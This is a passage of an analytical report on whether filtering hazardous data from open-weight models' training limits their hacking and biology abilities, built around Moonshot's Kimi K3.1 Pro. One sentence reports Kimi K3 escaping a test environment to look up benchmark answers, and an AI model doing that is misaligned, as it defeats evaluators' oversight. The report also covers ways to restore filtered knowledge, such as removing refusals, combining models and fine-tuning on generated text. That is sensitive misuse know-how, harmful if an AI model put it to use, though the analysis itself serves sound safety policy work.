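In October, after GLM-5.3 came out, Epoch AI reached a similar figure by combining several hacking tests into one index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The lag varies by subject. Epoch AI's average for general ability in 2026 was four months, but its *Open-weight models* also lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Epoch AI had put the general lag at about three months in October 2025, so the evidence does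 not show open-weight models steadily catching up in everything.

Any such figure describes the lag at one point in time. If an open-weight model is four months behind at release and nobody publishes a better one for two months, attackers are then using a model six months behind.

The lag matters most to makers of closed models and to people defending computer systems, who want to know how long they have before a new ability becomes freely available. A developer of open-weight models needs to know how soon another downloadable model will match its own. During the second half of 2026 that happened quickly in hacking:

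| Strongest open-weight model at hacking | Weights published | Next to take the lead | Time in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | mid-June | Kimi K3, late July | about 6 weeks |
| Kimi K3 | late July | GLM-5.3, late August | about 1 month |
| GLM-5.3 | late August | Kimi K3.1 Pro, early November | about 10 weeks |

If Z.ai had removed all hacking knowledge from GLM-5.2, an attacker would have waited about six weeks for Kimi K3. An attacker without the hardware to run a model that large would have waited about ten weeks, until GLM-5.3. These 2026 waits are much shorter than the six-month average wait for a second adequate model in the earlier example with five equally fast developers.

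Cost also affects whether a substitute is good enough. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network costs roughly $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. At $1.19 per attempt, an attacker can afford to fail many times. Against a real company, though, each failure might alert the defenders, a risk not measured in the simulations.

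### Biology

OpenAI's August 2025 tests are still the fullest public comparison of open-weight models on hazardous biology. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 came close to gpt-oss in those tests. Zhang notes that on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind a leading closed OpenAI model, and the best models, some of them open-weight, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

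However, good scores did not mean that a beginner could rely on the models in a laboratory. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation Active Site, novices attempted laboratory work with help from AI models but did not gain the expected advantage. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts for SecureBio, together with the research institute RAND. They found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing holding the novices back. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

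The trial was not about open-weight models in particular, but it affects how much the 2025 comparison can show. A substitute from mid-2025 was probably less useful to a beginner than its scores implied, and one that performed like a good 2026 model would be more useful. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) examines more generally how far biosecurity tests are from an estimate of real-world risk.

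The closest thing to a direct measurement of an open-weight model's hazardous biology capability in 2026 is an evaluation of GLM-5.2 by the safety nonprofit SaferAI. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, and it refused none of the tasks. If that result is right and applies to other open-weight models, they lag about as little in biology as in hacking. But this is one evaluation of one model, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, has since released a stronger model.

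CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI scored compliance and level of detail but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test measured GLM-5.2's willingness to answer more than its knowledge.

SecureBio's BioTIER test has the same limitation for this purpose. It consists of 542 prompts, written by specialists and sorted by risk, and SecureBio now runs it regularly on models from ten developers. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) records which dangerous prompts the models refuse and which harmless ones they answer. These results are useful for closed models, but people can remove an open-weight model's refusals.

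Ordinary scientific knowledge is easier to judge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 90.4% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%. An attacker who mainly needs graduate-level science explained can therefore get nearly as good an explanation from a downloadable model as from GPT-5.5. These scores do not measure knowledge of the specialised and dangerous parts of virology that a filter is supposed to remove.

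*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes an informal comparison from September 2026. A researcher gave several models a legitimate question about preparing clinical samples, and a colleague with expertise in the subject graded their reports. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro each got 85%, and the closed model Claude Opus 5 got 75%. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Kimi K3 also got 75% when set to a lower level of effort, so the gap between the models may mean little. All of them could search for and read papers, so the grades partly reflect how well they used documents. The experiments on filtered models showed that removing knowledge from training data does much less to limit that ability.

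Most detailed public testing in biology covers closed models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards, before OpenAI released it in November 2026. Nothing as thorough appears to be public for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, although anyone with enough computing power could download and test them. Governments may know more than they publish, since a ranking of models by dangerous biology ability would help attackers choose one. The hacking results can't substitute for biology tests, because UK AISI cautions against drawing conclusions from them about other abilities.

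For chemical weapons, none of these evaluations gives a separate score. General chemistry questions in tests such as GPQA Diamond are a poor replacement.

### Which developers say they filter

There seems to be no public survey of which open-weight developers filter their training data, so the available evidence is scattered statements. OpenAI said it had filtered biology data for gpt-oss, and Moonshot said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Deep Ignorance* describes a biology filter in detail, but for small research models, not commercial ones.

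Developers also use filtering for specialised biological models, such as protein language models, which are usually open-weight. UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason it was acceptable to publish such a model. These models are smaller than the leading chatbots and easier to train, so another team can more easily produce an unfiltered substitute.

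There is little public information about how Z.ai, DeepSeek, and most other leading open-weight developers filter their training data. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking or safeguards. Z.ai did publish hacking scores for GLM-5.3, but those scores don't show what it left out of the training data.

A developer's statement that it filters hazardous knowledge doesn't establish that its model lacks that knowledge. OpenAI's filtering seems to have had little effect on gpt-oss's biology ability, so gpt-oss could still serve as a substitute.

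### Where others already carry the knowledge

For cyberattacks, existing open-weight models already have the hazardous knowledge that a new model no stronger than GLM-5.3 would have. Attackers can download models that carry out attacks on weakly defended networks and turn published security fixes into working attacks on a major browser. Filtering a new model of similar strength would barely hinder an attacker who is willing to switch and able to run the alternatives. The strength of available models may now be higher than GLM-5.3's. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the open-weight Kimi model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks.

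The premise that other models already carry the hazardous knowledge fails for an open-weight model that would be clearly better at hacking than any other available for download. GLM-5.3 did not break into Chrome in Epoch AI's tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro did not complete UK AISI's hardest new network. A downloadable model that could do these things would give attackers new abilities. Filtering could keep those abilities from them for a while, though based on what happened in 2026, a rival might publish an equally capable model within one to three months.

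In biology, other downloadable models already have graduate-level scientific knowledge and can do most of what gpt-oss could do in 2025. They may be only a few months behind the best closed models, but the main evidence for that is SaferAI's evaluation of GLM-5.2. That is too little evidence for a developer to dismiss filtering as pointless, especially if its new model is unusually good at virology or at troubleshooting experiments. The developer would first have to run the same biology tests on its own model and on the best open-weight alternatives, with refusals removed from all of them.

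## A worked case: Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro became the strongest open-weight model at hacking when its weights came out in November 2026, even though Moonshot had filtered its training data. The company trained one version with material about cyberattacks and another without it, gave both the same hacking test, and released the filtered version. Developers of leading models rarely report such a comparison, and its measured results can be used to calculate what one developer's filtering changes.

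### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3, the model from July, with a much larger amount of further training. Much of that training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the score of each attempt determines how the model's weights change. The tasks came from hundreds of fields.

As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it that. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company thinks some of the skill came from security tasks in the reinforcement learning and the rest from security material in the mid-training text. Mid-training follows pretraining and uses more carefully chosen text. Moonshot removed the security material from both mid-training and reinforcement learning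 and kept general coding tasks.

Moonshot did not try to remove every skill related to software flaws. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the company wants organisations to be able to use the model to check their own code.

Moonshot also applied its filter late, after K3 had already been trained. K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking, which was enough to attack weakly defended networks in the July tests by UK AISI and CAISI. The filter could only limit what the model learned on top of K3, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were never trained on the hazardous text.

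Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's apps and API from the day it was announced. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the next day that they were on Hugging Face. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as K3, and is just as hard to run.

### The exploit test

Moonshot measured the effect with an unpublished test called xdev-bench-hard. Its tasks use real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the programming platform Node.js and the mail server Exim, with the software's usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to take control of the program, and retrieve a hidden string as proof. A task counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

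Moonshot reported these scores. The last column assumes that the test has 21 tasks:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 100% | 21 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered version | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The number 21 is inferred from the scores. It is the smallest number of tasks that produces all five percentages, though a multiple such as 42 would also fit.

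If there are 21 tasks, the filtered model solved two fewer than the unfiltered version. General training had enabled the unfiltered version to solve 12 more tasks than K3, so filtering removed only a sixth of that gain. Maier welcomes the comparison but calls the effect more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests, since 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

The same result looks better when counted in failures, which doubled from two to four. When a model already solves nearly every task, a test has little room to show a difference, and a harder test might have separated the two versions more clearly. But luck could easily produce a gap of two tasks out of 21, since a rerun might turn a narrow failure into a success, or the reverse.

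The limit of three attempts matters too, because a real attacker can keep trying. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the scores would imply that the unfiltered version succeeds in about 54% of single attempts and the released version in about 43%. With five attempts per task instead of three, the released version would solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the released version might never solve some of them, so this calculation probably exaggerates how easily extra attempts make up for filtering.

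These percentages don't measure how often real attacks would succeed. Antipov points out that the model got a hint and the vulnerable code in advance, and had no strict limit on time or on how much text it could generate. An attacker who has to find an unknown flaw in a program without its source code faces a much harder problem.

### What the filtering kept from attackers

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had the highest reported score of any substitute on this test, at 85.7%. Publishing the unfiltered version would have raised the best score available to an attacker by 4.8 points, to 90.5%. The released version scored lower than DeepSeek's model, so it did not raise the best available score.

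Therefore, 4.8 points of the 9.5-point cut provided protection, which is one task if the test has 21. The rest only took Moonshot's model below a level that DeepSeek already offered.

This result assumes that people could download V4.1-Flash and that no downloadable model was better. The first assumption is probably true, since DeepSeek usually publishes its weights and Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, calls V4.1-Flash open. If it is false, and no other downloadable model scored above 81%, the full 9.5 points would count as protection. If GLM-5.3, for example, would have scored 90.5% or more on the same test, the second assumption is false and the filtering protected nobody.

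The two models rank in the opposite order on an outside test. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 64% on its Cyber Index, V4.1-Flash 57% and Kimi K3 41%. The two tests measure different things and may have used different versions of DeepSeek's model.

If the Cyber Index is the better guide, both conclusions change. The filtered release raised the open-weight frontier by up to seven points, but the filtering also protected more than the first calculation suggests. Because the filtered model is then the best one available, attackers cannot find elsewhere any of the capability that filtering removed. The number of points removed is unknown because Artificial Analysis had no unfiltered version to test.

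Either way, going by the pace of 2026, another developer would probably match the unfiltered version within a few months.

### Moonshot's release policy

Moonshot gave a general rule along with the scores. It aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The absolute frontier includes closed models. Maier adds that Moonshot wants capability to spread gradually and describes K3.1 Pro as still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under this policy, open weights can keep improving at hacking as long as closed models reach each level of capability first.

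The unfiltered version would also have complied with the policy on Moonshot's own test, where it scored 90.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100%. The published scores alone therefore do not explain why the policy required a cut. Moonshot may have wanted a margin for error, or may have had other results that put the unfiltered version closer to the frontier.

Using closed models as the yardstick has a more basic problem. OpenAI's safeguards may stop a criminal from getting anything close to a perfect score out of GPT-5.6 Sol, so that person's best substitute is whatever the safeguards let through, or another downloadable model. A release can score well below the best models overall and still give such an attacker a large improvement. The jump from K3's 33.3% to K3.1 Pro's 81% would have been such an improvement if DeepSeek's model had not already been available.

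The policy also withholds less as closed models improve, because the level of ability that Moonshot may publish rises with them. If Moonshot treated three months as the minimum gap, an ability that first appeared in a closed model in January could be in open weights by April. UK AISI and Epoch AI have estimated the actual lag in hacking at four to seven months, so a three-month minimum would let open-weight models come closer to the frontier than they usually have.

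Once another open-weight developer matches Moonshot's unfiltered version, the filtering mainly affects Moonshot's own users, including those who want to test their own systems. The policy can delay an ability's appearance in open weights, but it doesn't prevent it permanently.

A delay can still be useful, because software makers can use closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have a comparable model that nobody monitors. Moonshot argues that open weights help with the same work, because more organisations can inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention. This does help, especially for organisations that can't send their code to another company. But attackers get the weights on the same day as the owners of these systems, and owners who rarely inspect an old system may also be slow to fix it.

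Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for caution. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning the export of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting AI tools for finding software flaws. Anyone abroad can download published weights, so such rules could greatly affect a Beijing company that releases them. The proposal was still open for comment, and the timing may be a coincidence.

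### Criticism and outside tests

The main weakness of Moonshot's evidence is that outsiders cannot repeat the comparison, because the test is private and the company published only the filtered version. O'Brien and colleagues released both their filtered and unfiltered models, which later allowed Rosati and colleagues to challenge their results. Moonshot could hardly publish its unfiltered version without releasing the knowledge it had withheld, but it could give a government institute private access to both versions.

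Outsiders might also want to check how well Moonshot isolated the test. Constantin notes that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online. The flaws in Moonshot's test are publicly known, so a model that got online might find help with them. That would raise the scores of both versions and could hide part of the difference between them.

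Moonshot has also reported no test of adversarial fine-tuning, and Antipov writes that nobody yet knows how hard restoring the weakened skills would be. It may be easier than in biology. O'Brien and colleagues placed much of their hope in the scarcity of good training material, whereas descriptions of software flaws and their fixes are public and plentiful. The released version also has little to regain, since it trails the unfiltered one by only 9.5 points. But few groups have the hardware to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and those that do may have better options.

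OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show that a developer can study this risk before release. A similar test of K3.1 Pro would start from the filtered version and measure how much further training it takes to reach 90.5%. If a small amount is enough, the filtering would mostly hinder people who use the model without training it further.

In an online discussion in October, O'Brien called Moonshot's results on its private tests fairly weak and complained that Reuters had left this out of its headline, which reported that the company had curbed the model's hacking ability. O'Brien wrote that one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", or presenting a minor measure as a serious one. The criticism of the coverage applies more to the headline than to the article, which gave both scores and noted that the released version still outperformed K3.

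O'Brien worried more broadly that companies treat filtering as a robust solution despite the known ways around it. One reader, who had seen open-weight developers say very little about filtering, asked which companies were doing this. O'Brien also conceded that *Deep Ignorance* may have been too optimistic about the method.

Another reader thought the concern was misplaced for a different reason, arguing that companies that advertise filtering tend to publish a much worse model under the same name as their good one to get easy credit for openness. O'Brien replied that K3.1 Pro was hard to dismiss as inconsequential. The reader answered that the model Moonshot was demonstrating might well matter, but predicted that the weights due in November would not.

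That prediction seems to have been wrong. TechNode describes the published weights as Moonshot's flagship model, and K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's new simulated networks, which are better defended than its earlier ones. The comparison also supports Moonshot's claim to have stayed behind the absolute frontier, since Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's most capable model. UK AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has stayed roughly the same, while the hacking ability anyone can download has increased.

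Those results show how much ability was left after filtering, but not how much the filtering removed. UK AISI compared K3.1 Pro with another company's closed model, and attacking a whole network takes more than writing exploits. The unfiltered version might have done better on the same networks, perhaps even on the hardest one, which neither K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed.

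## Whether filtering protects against later, more capable models

Developers have a reason to filter new models even when people can already download unfiltered ones. Today's unfiltered models will still be available in five years, but by then they will be far behind the best models. An old model may contain hazardous knowledge, but it makes mistakes, loses track of long tasks and needs a user who can tell good advice from bad. A model with the same knowledge, much stronger reasoning and the ability to work alone for days would be far more dangerous. If developers filter every new model, only the older, weaker ones will contain this knowledge.

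### Old knowledge and new abilities

Two open-weight models from the first half of 2026 illustrate the argument. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 in January, and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for both, along with Inkling, the American company's own open-weight model from July:

| Model | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Computer tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Professional work (GDPval-AA rating) |
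|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.9% | 51.3% | 1009 |
| Inkling | 87.2% | 63.8% | 1238 |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.5% | 82.7% | 1514 |

Some of these scores come from the models' own developers, so small differences mean little. Kimi K2.5 is within two points of GLM-5.2 on science questions but far behind on work a model has to do by itself. If the professional-work rating works like a chess rating, GLM-5.2 would win about 95% of direct comparisons against Kimi K2.5.

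Suppose Z.ai had filtered hazardous biology knowledge out of GLM-5.2 and Moonshot had left it in Kimi K2.5. An attacker choosing between them in the summer of 2026 would have had to give up either that knowledge, by using GLM-5.2, or a large amount of ability, by using Kimi K2.5.

Filtering a new model could limit an attacker even if an older model already has the hazardous knowledge. Suppose a hazardous task requires both knowledge and general ability, each scored from 0 to 1, and a model's usefulness for the task is the product of the two. An old unfiltered model with knowledge of 0.8 and ability of 0.4 scores 0.32. A new unfiltered model with the same knowledge and an ability of 0.9 scores 0.72. If filtering cuts the new model's knowledge to 0.2, its score drops to 0.18, and the attacker does better with the old model. Filtering has then lowered the attacker's best score by 0.40, from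 0.72 to 0.32. This reduction grows as new models gain ability, because the old model's score stays at 0.32.

All this assumes that nobody publishes an unfiltered model with an ability of 0.9. During 2026, rivals matched the leading open-weight model's hacking ability within one to three months.

Experiments support one part of the argument, that filtered models do not simply catch up as they get bigger. In the largest models that Rathi and Radford trained, a model filtered by document knew as much medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 30 times less compute. When the filter removed single tokens instead, the factor was about 7,000. If the compute behind leading models, adjusted for better training methods, grows tenfold each year, a new document-filtered model would know as much about the removed field as an unfiltered model from 18 months earlier. With token filtering, the gap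 would be almost four years. These are rough illustrations, since the experiment used small models and the calculation assumes that nobody restores the knowledge.

Protein models show a similar pattern. When Maiwald and colleagues increased model size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Filtered models improved only 36% as much, though the uncertainty is wide, from 13% to 60%. On other proteins, they improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models.

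*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) offers an explanation. Marosi and Antal trained models on chess games, molecules and ordinary text, and withheld the training signal for one skill at a time. A model learns a skill partly from examples of it and partly from the rest of its data. In the chess models, the other data was at first worth about 15% as much as direct examples, but only about 1.5% as much once the models had improved, so a better model loses more when the examples are missing.

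### Getting the missing knowledge from an older model

An attacker can use the old and new models together, most simply by asking the old model a question and putting its answer in the new model's prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models make good use of information in the prompt. If the old model's answers raise the new model's knowledge from 0.2 to 0.7, the combination scores 0.63, and filtering lowers the attacker's score by only 0.09 instead of 0.40.

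Researchers studied combinations like this before filtering attracted much attention. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker, more compliant one. The strong model handled difficult steps that looked harmless, and the weaker one did the rest. Together they completed harmful tasks that neither could do reliably alone.

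In that work, the weaker model was useful because it answered requests that the stronger one refused. Paired with a filtered model, it would have to supply knowledge, which may be harder to pass on. A long task can depend on the missing knowledge at many points, and a beginner may not recognise them or know what to ask. The weaker model's mistakes also carry over. Models from 2025 often gave novices incorrect laboratory advice, and a new model that never learned the subject may be poor at spotting the errors. The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 is therefore optimistic for a beginner but more plausible for an expert, who would have less trouble with both problems.

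An attacker could also have the old model write a lot of text on the missing subject and fine-tune the new model on it. This weakens one of the main hopes in *Deep Ignorance*, that good training material would be scarce and expensive. An unfiltered open-weight model can produce text cheaply, although it can't supply facts it never learned, and its errors end up in the training data. No public test seems to have measured how much hazardous knowledge a strong filtered model can gain this way.

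The evidence is better on how quickly models learn a withheld subject from good material. Marosi and Antal removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they then continued training it on the unfiltered data, it closed half the gap with 2.1% of the training text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

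Recovering most of the lost ability took longer. At first, 18% of the Rust programs the filtered model wrote would compile, meaning they could be turned into working software. After further training equal to 13% of the original run, 37% compiled, close to the unfiltered model's 41%. The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* were only about 0.055% of the original training, so the filtered models' resistance in that experiment may partly reflect how short the attack was.

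A model can also need less text to learn a withheld subject as it improves. In another experiment, Marosi and Antal let a model read sentences naming the capitals of countries but did not train it to predict the names. When they later added that training, a model at one stage needed 15% of the text required to learn the capitals from scratch, and at a more advanced stage it needed 1.8%. Learning a scrambled list that gave countries the wrong capitals took twelve times as much text as learning the real one, so the model had already picked up much of what it needed. This method removes less than deleting documents does. When they deleted documents about astronomy, Rust or Chinese, the share of text that smaller models needed showed no clear trend with model size.

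Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in their protein models, where larger ones needed more data to recover. The two results may be compatible. Marosi and Antal measured what it took to reach a fixed level of skill, while Maiwald and colleagues required each model to match an unfiltered model of the same size, which is a higher standard for a larger model. An attacker usually needs only enough knowledge for a particular task, so the fixed level is probably the more relevant measure.

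Developers could respond by making the knowledge harder to learn. The suppression that Glarou and Jaggi added to filtering worked better in larger models. It tripled the amount of medical text needed to undo the protection in a model with 113 million parameters, and increased it twentyfold in one with about a billion. If that trend continued in much larger models, attackers could find it seriously difficult to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. But they could avoid fine-tuning by putting an old model's answers in the prompt.

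### Developers who train on other models' outputs

Hazardous knowledge could also pass from an old model to a new one without any attacker. Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. But in the final phase, the company used data generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. Raschka, who writes about language model design, explains that the company used this data at the start of post-training, the stage after the main training run. Most of the post-training computing then went into reinforcement learning.

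Inkling learned from Kimi K2.5 and then surpassed it at autonomous work, scoring well above it on terminal tasks and professional work. Filtering is supposed to prevent this combination. There is no evidence that Inkling acquired hazardous knowledge from Kimi K2.5. Developers normally use another model's answers to teach a model how to answer questions and use tools, and a few million ordinary examples may contain nothing dangerous. But a developer that carefully filters its web text and then trains on another model's answers without checking them could put back some of what it removed.

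This problem is easier to fix than deliberate misuse, because the developer can run the same filter over the generated text. A popular teacher model that lacks hazardous knowledge can't pass it on to the models that other developers train on its outputs, which is a benefit of filtering that comparisons between models leave out.

In the joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 did well on general tests but scored 32% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain this weakness. Michael Kratsios, a US government science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced questions about hacking, so data collected from Fable would contain many examples of programming and few of attacks. K3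 could then have picked up the general skills without the dangerous ones.

The explanation is plausible, but The Decoder inferred it, and the two institutes did not test it. As The Decoder acknowledges, K3's lag also fits the usual gap of several months between open and closed models in hacking. Three months later, K3.1 Pro was much better at writing exploits, despite Moonshot's filtering. K3 may have lacked practice at long technical tasks more than it lacked information about attacks.

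If The Decoder is right, a closed model's safeguards can filter what other models learn from it. An open-weight model doesn't provide this protection, because anyone can remove its refusals before collecting its answers to train another model.

### Working out what the filter removed

A sufficiently capable model might work out the missing knowledge from the science and programming left in its training data, without drawing on an older model. Soon after O'Brien and colleagues published their results in 2025, a reader objected that the only ways to prevent this were to remove physics and chemistry altogether or to weaken the model's reasoning.

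Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* takes a more hopeful view of biology. It disputes the common assumption that dangerous abilities rise automatically with general intelligence. It argues that much biological knowledge consists of experimental findings, such as which conditions and materials worked, which a model learns from particular documents and could not easily deduce. If so, a developer could remove those documents and leave ordinary uses almost unaffected.

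Thinking Machines presents this as a hypothesis. It acknowledges that a capable model might still reconstruct the missing knowledge, and that dangerous and ordinary knowledge may be too closely mixed to separate. The company publishes open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open-weight models, but it did not compare filtered and unfiltered versions, so these tests do not settle the question.

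Marosi and Antal's experiments suggest that whether filtering protects against later, more capable models depends on the kind of knowledge removed. They trained some chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check. When one of these models first encountered a check, it ranked the move a human had played highest among the legal replies about two-thirds of the time, almost as often as normally trained models did. It had learned a good deal about sensible replies to check from games that contained no checks.

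The models were worse at recognising which moves a check rules out. In pairs of positions where the same two moves swapped between legal and illegal, the largest of these models preferred the legal move both times in 78% of pairs, compared with 65% for the smallest and 93% to 97% for normally trained models. This part of the skill therefore improved with size even without any examples.

Molecules gave a very different result. In a common way of writing molecules as text, a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model that was never trained to predict those digits gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the researchers restored that training, the probability was 0.36. The model had not worked out the convention on its own, but it learned it almost immediately from examples.

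Some biological knowledge probably resembles the ring digits. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing certain families of viral proteins from the training data harmed performance mostly on those families, and training on other families did little to make up for the loss. That supports the Thinking Machines hypothesis, at least for protein models, which do not reason in words as chatbots do.

They also gave a filtered model further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, all of which the filter had allowed. Its ability to predict mutations in viral proteins improved, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same training, so it stayed ahead. Permitted data can therefore restore part of a missing ability.

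Hacking looks more like chess, because K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 suggests that much of the skill came from general training in programming and long tasks. K3 had already learned about security, so the gain does not show that a model could become good at hacking from ordinary code alone. A cleaner experiment would train models of increasing programming ability without any security material and test how well each one hacks.

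Hacking knowledge is likely to be easy to reconstruct, because a model can read a program's code, try an attack, see whether it worked and try again, all within minutes. Thinking Machines mentions Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. No filter could have removed descriptions of those flaws, since nobody had written any. In biology, a model can guess which conditions an experiment needs, but someone has to run the experiment to check the guess.

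The two fields differ only in degree, though. Plenty of biology follows from general principles, and K3's strong general scores and weak exploit scores suggest that hacking skill can lag behind other abilities for a while.

Anthropic's experience is discouraging even for biology. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, wrote in 2026 that filtering only information directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on its models' abilities. A stronger filter would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less reliable as models got better at doing their own research with tools.

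Wei gave no figures, and O'Brien replied that the account omitted basic details, such as how thorough the filter was and which tests the company had used. The effect may have been small because the models reasoned their way to the missing knowledge, or because much of it was scattered through ordinary scientific text. Either would be a problem for a narrow filter. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred knowledge from pieces of information in their training data, and they consider it unclear whether larger models will need increasingly extensive filtering.

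### O'Brien's reassessment

*Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, O'Brien, became more pessimistic in the autumn of 2026 after reconsidering what models are useful for. In 2025, the team had argued that an attacker with a search engine has little need for a model. O'Brien now thinks this argument relied too much on that summer's chatbots, which people mostly used to answer questions.

O'Brien knows how to program, but reported still getting enormous help from Claude agents that automate experiments around the clock. Similarly, an attacker who has the right documents and understands them could still benefit from a model that does the work.

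This judgment about how models have changed does not rest on a new experiment. It carries some weight because O'Brien had good reason to defend the earlier work. The team had also warned in 2025 that none of the defences it tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt.

Developers would want to keep hazardous knowledge out of models with stronger reasoning because such models make that knowledge more dangerous. But stronger reasoning also makes it easier for a filtered model to use a document, learn from a few examples or fill a gap by itself. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve. O'Brien thinks the lasting solution would be a model that can neither learn the dangerous material nor reason about it when a user supplies it. Nobody knows how to build one, and O'Brien thinks it would require new science,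 not just larger versions of existing methods.

### How long the separation lasts

In cybersecurity, the knowledge in old models loses value quickly because a known flaw is of little use for attacking systems that have installed the fix. But a new model with strong programming skills can look for new flaws itself, so filtering probably protects only briefly. If one developer filters alone, a reasonable upper estimate for how long the protection lasts is one to three months, the time rivals needed to catch up in 2026.

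Established laboratory biology doesn't go out of date, so an unfiltered model from 2026 will be as good a source of it in 2030 as it is now. Filtering later models can't keep textbook knowledge, or anything else that older models explain well, from an attacker who can use an older model alongside a newer one.

Filtering protects more when it removes specialised experimental knowledge that older models never learned or often get wrong, including findings published after their training ended. A new model would have trouble deducing such details. The benefit is greatest against beginners, who may not know what is missing. It shrinks if the details are easy to find online, because the new model can then search for them.

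It is unclear how long this separation would last. It could end when another developer publishes an unfiltered model of similar strength, or when filtered models become capable enough to complete the task with an incomplete source. Biology has too little public testing to estimate when either would happen. A single developer should probably expect the separation to last months, since even knowledge that no model can work out for itself becomes available once a rival releases a capable model without filtering it out. For the separation to last years, most leading open-weight developers would have to filter too.

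## Why each developer has reason to wait for the others

Each developer can see that its own filtering achieves little while a rival's open-weight model contains the same knowledge. It may therefore wait for the others to filter first, and they may be waiting for the same reason.

### The weakest-link problem

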